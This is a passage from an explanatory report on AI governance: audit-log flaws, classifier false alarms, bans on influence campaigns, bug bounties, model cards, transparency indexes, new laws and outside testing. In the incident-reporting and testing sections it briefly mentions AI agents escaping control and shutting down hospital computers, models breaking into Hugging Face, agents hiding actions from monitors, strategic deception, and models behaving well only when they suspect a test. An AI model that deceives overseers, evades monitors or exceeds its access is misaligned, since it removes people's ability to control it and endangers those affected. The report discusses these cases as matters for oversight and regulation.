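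By Korman's account, Microsoft handled his report quickly but communicated badly. Copilot's behaviour changed within six days, while Microsoft was officially still trying to reproduce the problem. The company planned the full fix for 17 August and rated the flaw "important" but not "critical". It refused to issue a CVE, a public reference number for a security flaw, and told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman published his article on 19 August, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

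Microsoft told Korman that it issues these numbers when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. That rule is sensible for most faults in online services, but it fits this one poorly because a customer with an incomplete log may well need to act. A hospital, for example, might need to reopen an inquiry that had cleared an employee of reading a celebrity's medical file.

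In its 2026 report, Microsoft explains that a separate logging system had captured the missing activity. Staff analysed more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation. Microsoft has since used the same system to speed up other investigations.

The second set of records was a strength, because nobody could have investigated without it. But the conclusion addresses only part of Korman's objection. He argued that entries could disappear by accident, which makes a log wrong even without an attacker. Exploitation is also hard to recognise, because a dishonest employee and an honest one may both ask Copilot to summarise a file they have permission to open. Microsoft does not report how many entries were missing or whether it restored them for customers.

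The year's delay after Bargury's disclosure looks like the more serious failure. Microsoft had the information it needed but did not fix the problem after the first report.

### False alarms

Researchers send a company thousands of reports a year, but its classifiers can raise thousands of alarms a day. Because harmful conversations are rare, most of these alarms will be false, as with the crisis messages in the teenagers' chatbot example.

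Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 flags, but only 99 of them, or about 1%, are for harmful conversations. The table shows how the same classifier performs when harm is more common.

| Harmful conversations per million | Real flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is real |
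|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, 10,100 flags take about 505 hours. The company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days to keep up, and they would see about 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Reviewers in this position soon start to dismiss flags out of habit. Automatically banning every flagged user would instead punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

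A slower, more accurate classifier can filter the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If it keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive 94 real cases and 200 false alarms, which they can check in about 15 hours. The company misses five more harmful conversations, and the gain is smaller if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

Looking at several conversations from one account also helps. If the classifier's errors were random, an innocent user with 20 conversations would have about one chance in 1,000 of getting three or more false flags. But errors usually aren't random, because some users keep raising the same subject for innocent reasons. A nurse who asks about overdoses will set off the same classifier every week, and so will a novelist writing about a murder. It is therefore better to have a person review an account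 with repeated flags than to ban it automatically.

The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A chatbot can offer a helpline number on weak evidence, because an unnecessary one does little harm. A ban needs stronger evidence, a human decision and a way to appeal, because the user may lose years of saved work.

### Bans on coordinated misuse

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations or accounts. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. It banned the accounts involved.

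The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the think tank's local employees apparently did their research in good faith. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the operators hid their location with VPNs.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their bosses, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports covered wages, hiring and dismissals, which convinced OpenAI's investigators that the operators controlled the think tank (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026). A propaganda classifier would have found little to flag in a memo about wages, so investigators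 had to understand what the account's owners were doing.

They also had to check the Russian operators' claims, since the operators took credit for some events they had not caused. Other claims had more support. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

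OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 on a six-level scale and the Iranian one 4. Johnson notes that few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* explains that the scale describes how far a campaign's material spreads, which is different from how many people it persuades. When the Russians circulated a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz, the Bolivian government publicly denied the story. The denial is evidence that the recording spread, but it may also have stopped people from believing it.

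The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate publications.

A ban also leaves the published material in place. In this case, only the websites could remove it. The Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, but one invented journalist's posts were still on the community pages of Daily Kos, a US news site, when NPR reported the story.

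Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian operation had come back and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such activity seldom stays on one platform. Each company sees only part of the operation and may find that part unremarkable.

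Companies therefore exchange leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a tip from WhatsApp led the company to a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI then passed further information to other companies and the authorities. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit worked with police in several countries to dismantle a fraud network that used AI to target older people. A ban alone would have done little more than delay the fraudsters while they opened new accounts.

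Public reports of bans can harm the reputation of organisations that cannot easily respond. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) linked banned Russian accounts to the promotion of the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute disputed the French newspaper Le Monde's coverage of the findings but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, which weakens its defence. Still, outsiders cannot read the conversations OpenAI relied on, so they have to trust its investigators or look for other evidence.

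### Rewards for outside researchers

Google pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in its other AI products as well as in the Chrome agent. According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), the company launched a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025 and had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports through older schemes.

The size of a reward in Google's AI bug bounty depends on the product and the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Search, the Gemini apps, Gmail and Drive among the flagship products, for which Google pays the most. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of these products can earn $20,000, and reporting one that steals sensitive data can earn $15,000, according to SecurityWeek. Exceptional reports can earn up to $30,000.

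TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that the programme excludes problems with content, such as invented facts. Google wants people to report these through the feedback tool inside the product, because it records the model version and the context that engineers need to diagnose the fault. This is a good technical reason, but it means the programme may pay thousands for a way to alter a calendar and nothing for a month's work showing that a chatbot encourages eating disorders.

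Inviting experts to a short event seems to work well for finding AI flaws. In April 2025, a Google AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If Google counted these rewards in the $430,000 it announced that October, the event accounted for nearly all the money it had paid for AI flaws by then. Reports at the event earned roughly $5,700 on average. Reports at a similar event for cloud computing two months later earned more than twice as much, perhaps because the flaws were more serious.

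Researchers want more than money. Korman complained that Microsoft made status changes without explaining them and said nothing to customers, and a larger payment would not have resolved either complaint.

### Privacy and the study of conversations in bulk

OpenAI understood the Russian campaign because its investigators could read the operators' internal reports. The same access would let them read a small firm's redundancy plans or a teenager's account of abuse at home. A person or a program has to examine conversations to know which are harmful, and in the earlier example about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations were harmless.

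A company can limit the intrusion by hiding users' names from reviewers, recording which conversations each reviewer opens and deleting old data. Microsoft describes its detection tools as "privacy-reviewed", but the label does not specify who may read a conversation or why.

Deleting usage records protects users from leaks and curious employees, but it also destroys evidence. Google lets Gemini users have their activity deleted automatically. Microsoft keeps audit logs of its customers' use of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. A customer who learned of a flaw a year after it appeared would find about half of that year's logs gone.

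Developers can answer some questions about use without anyone reading an individual's conversations. For its *Copilot Usage Report 2025*, Microsoft analysed 37.5 million de-identified conversations in aggregate to learn how Copilot use varies by device and time of day. Its analysis of Copilot data also shows that health questions dominate use on phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations involve someone assessing their own symptoms. A product team can learn from this that follow-up questions about symptoms deserve careful testing.

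A stricter version could have a model summarise each conversation in one line without names, group similar summaries, and show staff only groups that include at least 1,000 people. Even then, a summary that mentions a rare disease and a small town might identify someone. The minimum size would also hide any campaign run from a few dozen accounts. Lowering it would reveal more of these campaigns but give ordinary users less privacy. To ban anyone, the company would also have to keep a link between the summaries and the accounts, which would undo some of the protection.

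### Business customers and open-weight models

Monitoring is harder when people use a model through another company's product. A bank that builds a chatbot on a developer's model has a duty of confidentiality to its customers, so it might not let the developer store or read the conversations. If 50,000 of the bank's customers reach the model through one account, the developer may be unable to tell them apart, and banning the account to stop one fraudster would cut off everyone else. Google's description of how it looks for misuse mentions only its consumer products.

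Microsoft gives business customers tools to do much of the monitoring themselves. Its systems can give each agent a verifiable identity and record what it does, and the customer's administrators can block an agent that acts improperly. This suits a large bank with a security team, but a six-person dental practice is unlikely to have anyone reading the logs. Even a well-staffed customer depends on the developer for complete logs, which Microsoft failed to provide in the Copilot case.

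When Microsoft uses other companies' AI applications, its Deployer Chapter requires teams to monitor them, write an incident plan, and report relevant problems to the developer where appropriate. Without such reports, a developer could keep selling a product with a fault that several customers had found separately.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer receives no logs from these copies and cannot ban their users. To learn how they are used, it has to rely on researchers, news reports and other public information.

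Google runs Gemini on its own computers and also releases open-weight models. If Gemini starts giving dangerous answers, Google can add a filter for all its users the same day. Google can also publish a safer version of an open-weight model that has this problem, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

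## Publishing documentation and meeting legal reporting duties

People who download an open-weight model, or build a product on a hosted one, have to rely on the developer's documentation. Until recently, developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish and when. The EU and several US states now require some of these documents, and also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

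### What each document can tell a reader

| Document | Contents | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results, limits and safeguards | Is this model suitable for summarising legal contracts? |
| Framework report | The company's case that a model's severe risks are acceptable | Why did Google judge that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level for cyberattacks? |
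| Application card | What a product does, its limits and what customers should do to use it safely | Does the agent ask before it sends an email? |
| Training-data summary | The main types and sources of training data | Did the developer use its customers' conversations? |
| Annual responsible AI report | Company-wide policies, totals and selected cases | Which products get an extra review? |

Application cards cover the product around a model, which a model card does not. Microsoft has published 20 cards for applications and platform services since January 2026, including one for Copilot Cowork. The cards also divide responsibility between Microsoft and its customers, so a customer who ignores a listed limitation may find it harder to blame Microsoft.

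Legislation is a major reason developers publish training-data summaries. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and Microsoft published summaries for MAI-Image-1 and a small reasoning model before the law took effect. A photographer may learn from such a summary that the developer used pictures from the public web, but not whether it used hers.

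### What the annual reports count

Microsoft's annual report gives totals for reviews, red-team operations, incident reports and training. It lists more than 500 educational resources on AI for employees, and over 45 sessions on responsible AI with more than 4,000 attendees. Google gives fewer totals, mainly the number of its red-team exercises.

Neither Microsoft's chapter on release reviews nor Google's account of its launch forums gives the number of launches that reviewers changed, delayed or refused. If annual reports give only the number of launches reviewed, a company whose reviewers delayed 200 of 2,500 launches and refused ten could report the same figure as one whose reviewers approved all 2,500 on the first day.

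The number of launches that reviewers refused would be hard to interpret by itself, because product teams that expect a strict review may fix problems or drop bad ideas beforehand. Outsiders would learn more from the number of launches that reviewers changed and the most common reasons, although a company could inflate that number with trivial edits.

Companies can publish outcomes when they want to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that one developer's transparency hub reports how many accounts it banned for breaking its usage policy and how many appeals it received. Those figures at least give readers a basis for asking how often the company reverses a ban.

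### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three relevant promises the company had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code that called for public reports on the capabilities and limits of advanced systems. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and any role that governments and other outsiders played in them.

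On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Because it lacked key results, such as details of red teaming, he suspected that Google had not finished testing, though he said the company might instead now be withholding results until a model reached all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). It still called the model a preview and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

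The longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google answered that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers, which it had not said when Fortune asked in April.

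Google has a partial defence, because the White House pledge, as Fortune quotes it, sets no deadline. But people use safety information to decide whether and how to use a model, so a report published three months into public use has lost much of its value. Calling the release a preview does not protect users from dangerous answers. The delay is not strong evidence that Google skipped its tests. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, records Google's conclusion that the model had not crossed its critical levels for autonomy, although outsiders had no way to know this in April.

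Google also changed its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) after publishing it. The introduction originally promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but the version posted on 9 May left this promise out. There may be an innocent reason, such as new results elsewhere in the card, but readers could notice the change only by finding a copy of the old version. Microsoft's log of changes to its frontier framework is a better example.

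Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research agent weeks after launch. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. However, it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had gone through a safety evaluation. Critics also found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave too little detail.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

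*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 covered the resources that went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six companies, the researchers gathered the information themselves with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

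| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers did not score Microsoft. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may score well on questions that were in its training data, so readers need this information to judge a good result.

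The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop overstates how much less transparent companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Also, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. This can lower scores because companies can use these reports to disclose information they have never published before. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped in 2025, even though it finished in the top group.

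The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by describing a weak safeguard clearly. Disclosures about water use and risk evaluation each earn a point, though a hospital choosing a chatbot would not weigh them equally. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which may be the most useful finding for judging responsible AI programmes. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, more indexes will have little effect on what these companies disclose, though legal duties might change it.

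### What the new laws require

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Technical documentation, a public training-data summary, and risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection |
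| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply with EU rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies helped to shape. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher on the index than other companies.

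California's law came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties don't apply to a company that builds an equally capable model with computing power below the threshold. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

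Four parts of SB 53 bear directly on problems with voluntary disclosure:

- **Timing.** A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to others for use, with an exception for access mainly meant for development or evaluation. A preview as widely available as Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably count.
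- **Keeping promises.** A developer must follow its own framework. This turns a voluntary policy into an enforceable one, but it also rewards vague writing, since a company can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate" steps.
- **Honesty.** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. Claims in a framework report therefore deserve somewhat more trust than a slogan about a secure model.
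- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

The whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, and far less for Google, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

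SB 53 also leaves out most everyday harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in thousands of separate conversations would not meet that definition, and neither would Grok's sexualised images. Outsiders can therefore expect better evidence about weapons and hacking risks than about chatbots' effects on teenagers.

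New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any US state. The audits may be the most important of these duties, because under the other laws developers mostly describe their own conduct.

### One incident and five deadlines

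Suppose a large developer offers an agent, built on a frontier model, in California, New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March 2027, its staff discover that the agent has escaped their control and shut down computers at hospitals in Los Angeles and Madrid. The shutdown has injured one patient and put others in immediate danger.

| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell | Rule |
|---|---|---|
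| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable public safety agency | California: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Friday 5 March | The European Commission's AI Office | EU code: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | New York State | RAISE Act: 72 hours |
| Monday 8 March | The AI Office, if the hospitals can recover fully | EU code: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
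| Thursday 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53: 15 days |

The legal team has to make some of these judgements before engineers know what happened. On Friday, for example, nobody may be sure whether the Madrid hospital can restore its records. The safe choice is to meet the shorter deadline and correct the report later.

Small changes in the facts can remove the duty to report. If the agent had shut down the computers without hurting anyone, the loss of control alone would not count as a critical safety incident in California. The developer would have to report it only if it met another part of the definition. One part covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face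 break-in, even though a regulator would most want to receive this kind of warning.

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor internal monitoring could miss or misread the early signs for weeks, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, and still report on time.

Californians might never learn the details of the hospital incident from the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Cal OES portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of these reports, but the totals will be anonymised.

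### How much to publish

The argument for disclosure is strongest when outsiders can act on the information, for instance by choosing another product or repeating a test. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would sell a car or plane first and look into its safety afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's experts, adopts the motto "trust but verify", but outsiders cannot verify a developer's claims if the developer keeps all the evidence.

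Companies also have good reason to keep some information secret, but less of it than they tend to claim. A list of the prompts that got a model to explain nerve agents would help someone planning to poison people, so a company should keep it private, but that doesn't justify withholding the overall failure rate.

Someone also has to check developers' reasons for withholding information. In Seoul, Google and other developers reserved the right to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to share them with their home governments instead. SB 53 allows similar redactions, but developers must describe and justify them. They must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves a record if a developer wrongly redacts an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

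Confidential reports to governments are a reasonable compromise for an unfixed security flaw. They work less well once the flaw is fixed, because other developers could use the details to avoid the same mistake. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement doesn't include organisations that use affected models, such as hospitals, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as limited to national security and public safety risks.

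SB 53 also keeps the public from seeing risk assessments of models that developers use internally. Large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public. The change lets companies avoid revealing unreleased products, but the public can't see assessments from the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's worst known incidents happened.

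The documentation workload looks manageable for large companies. If a developer releases 30 models a year and each model card takes 50 hours to write and check, that takes 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. Running the tests costs far more, but a careful company would run them anyway. Under SB 53, developers can use a model card as their legal report, and companies below the revenue threshold have to provide only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

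Reporting is harder during an incident because the engineers who understand the problem are also trying to stop it. California's reporting form therefore requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report once it knows more.

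## Working with governments, outside testers and civil society on tests and standards

Developers write most of the documents that the new laws require, so the public needs outsiders to test the models independently. Government institutes, private evaluators and civil society groups do some of this testing. They also work with companies on shared methods, a few of which become standards that every developer must meet.

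### How a partnership becomes a standard

The route usually has five steps, and the first is often a favour that the developer can withdraw.

1. **Access.** The developer lets an outside organisation use a model, sometimes before release.
2. **Joint testing.** Both sides test the model and find out where their results disagree.
3. **A shared method.** They agree how to write test cases, grade answers and count failures, so that others can repeat the work.
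4. **A benchmark or technical specification.** An industry or standards body publishes the method for any company to use.
5. **A procurement rule or law.** A government refuses to buy products that fall short, or makes compliance compulsory.

Many partnerships have not gone beyond an early stage. Microsoft, for example, has begun research with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, on how to detect techniques that compromise an agent's work. The partners are still looking for a method, so any standard is some way off.

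AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, scores a chatbot's answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Microsoft co-chairs a working group that is extending the benchmark beyond English, starting with languages and cultures from six places in Asia. Translating the English prompts would not be enough, because someone in Manila who wants to buy a stolen motorbike might use local slang that a translated prompt would miss.

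Developers use the AILuminate benchmark voluntarily. But even without a new law, a hospital could make a minimum grade a condition of its contract with a chatbot supplier.

C2PA, the standard for records of where a picture came from, has reached legislation. It began with a shared worry about fake media rather than with access to a model. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations founded the coalition behind it in 2021 and published a first specification the next year. Google joined later and reports that it contributed substantially to version 2.1. Google also says that its Pixel 10 was the first phone to build the records into its own camera app, and that it attaches them to pictures from its Nano Banana Pro image model.

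From January 2027, California's AB 853, a 2025 law, will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must also avoid knowingly stripping out that data, as far as is technically feasible. C2PA is the obvious candidate for the specification, though the law does not name it.

The law can stop websites from deleting the records, which the coalition could not do with a voluntary specification. But lawmakers left the technical content to a private group whose members sell phones, cameras, editing software and image generators. If those members weaken the next version of the specification, the legal duty may also weaken without a vote by legislators.

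### What outside testers can see

Google's memorandum of understanding with the UK AI Security Institute covers access to Google's proprietary models, joint reports and publications, technical cooperation and shared research. The two will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how misaligned models could harm people's wellbeing, and how AI could affect jobs, which they plan to examine by simulating real tasks. Google also gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from private evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

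Microsoft reports that it has invested in collaborations with CAISI and with AI safety and security institutes to strengthen its evaluations.

"Access" can mean very different things, and the kind of access determines which problems a tester can find.

| What the tester can use | A problem this could reveal | A problem it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product as customers get it | The chatbot gives a teenager dangerous diet advice | Dangerous knowledge that the filters hide |
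| The model without its filters | The model can explain how to make a nerve agent | The model behaves well only because it suspects a test |
| The model's written reasoning | The model mentions that the task looks artificial | A gap in the company's own monitoring |
| Staff, logs and monitoring systems | Agents can hide their actions from the monitors | Harm that appears only after millions of people use the product |

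METR and Redwood Research needed the last kind of access to find the flaw that could have let agents hide actions from OpenAI's monitors, because chatting with the finished model would not have revealed it.

Testers also need enough time and computing power. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 5,000 long tasks, a tester who can run 1,000 tasks before launch has only an 18% chance of seeing it happen at least once. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need about 15,000 runs. A company can therefore give an evaluator full access to a model a few days before launch and truthfully announce that independent experts have examined it, even though they may have had too little time to find rare dangerous behaviour.

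### Who may publish the results

Joint publications, such as those in Google's agreement with the UK institute, make results public, but they also let the developer dispute the wording as a co-author. Google's own report included outside evaluators' finding that Gemini 3 Pro had a tendency to strategic deception. METR and Redwood Research had more freedom in their review of OpenAI because they published their findings themselves, and they could tell readers that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

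The British agreement is part of a much larger partnership. Google is also giving UK scientists priority access to some of its research models and exploring how to fit Gemini to England's national curriculum, and it planned to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026. A government that wants these things has some reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company. There is no sign that this has softened the institute's findings, but a joint report might not reveal any softening.

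Private evaluators have a simpler conflict of interest. The developer picks them and can pick someone else next time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may lose the access needed to test the next model. A government institute does not need the developer's money, but it needs the same access, so it is only partly protected.

### Whether testers can stop a launch

At Google, outside testers provide evidence, and DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to launch. The testers can still influence that decision, because if the forum approved a model against a government institute's written warning and people were then hurt, its members would be under pressure to justify the approval. The warning has this influence only if it arrives before the launch and someone outside the company eventually reads it.

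Legislators in the United States want to give such warnings legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal use or release.
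- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three proposals, Hashim describes only the SAFE draft as directly limiting how fast developers may increase their models' capabilities. Its tests before internal use would also cover the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but the draft's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none.

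Hashim and colleagues also say that MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government already has some informal say over releases. Informal control can be quick, but a developer cannot easily appeal against it, and the public cannot check whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

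### Industry bodies and the Hiroshima reports

Companies also develop practices together. In 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of the most capable models. Its members share information about threats.

The Coalition for Secure AI works on security more broadly. Google is a founding member and has donated the data behind its risk map, which shows how an attack could reach each part of an AI system. As a result, everyone else starts from Google's way of dividing up the risks. That is probably acceptable because the map is free and detailed, provided that others can add the risks Google overlooked.

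The Hiroshima reporting framework is instead meant to make companies' reports easier to compare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it for the G7. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

When companies answer the same questions, readers can compare their answers and spot evasions more easily. But the companies are still describing themselves, so a developer with a weak review process could look better than one with a strong process by writing better answers.

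### How civil society and affected groups take part

Unions, teenagers, universities and local communities mostly take part by invitation. Microsoft describes several such projects:

- **Unions.** In January 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions. It includes channels for workers to report experiences that should inform how the company builds and deploys AI. Microsoft also seeks feedback through a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation.
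- **Teenagers.** With Cyberlite, an online safety organisation, Microsoft worked with 131 students aged 12 to 18 in India and Singapore on a guide to AI companions.
- **Universities.** Eighteen universities on six continents belong to an External Red Team Alliance that studies priority risks.
- **Communities with little AI in their own languages.** People in East Africa and South Asia helped design tools for farming, including speech recognition for six Kenyan languages that runs on mobile phones.

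The evidence that this advice changed anything is uneven. The Kenyan speech tools are the clearest case because they are products built with the people who needed them. Microsoft also used findings from a workshop with outside participants to refine its policies on chatbot memory. That is stronger evidence than a vague promise to listen, but it would be more convincing if readers knew which findings changed which policies.

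The teenagers' sessions led mainly to educational material, and Microsoft considers them very useful for teaching young people, parents and teachers about AI. That teaching is worthwhile and helps a lonely 14-year-old cope with a clingy chatbot, but a design change would make the chatbot less clingy. A company that takes advice only on educational material leaves the harder decision, whether to change the design, to its product managers.

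Uninvited outsiders have had clearer effects than invited ones. Meta removed the passages that let its chatbots flirt with children after Reuters asked about them. X fixed its age checks after Ofcom raised the problem. OpenAI accepted conditions on its restructuring because two attorneys general could have opposed it. These outsiders had publicity or legal power behind them, so the companies could not just acknowledge their input without acting on it.

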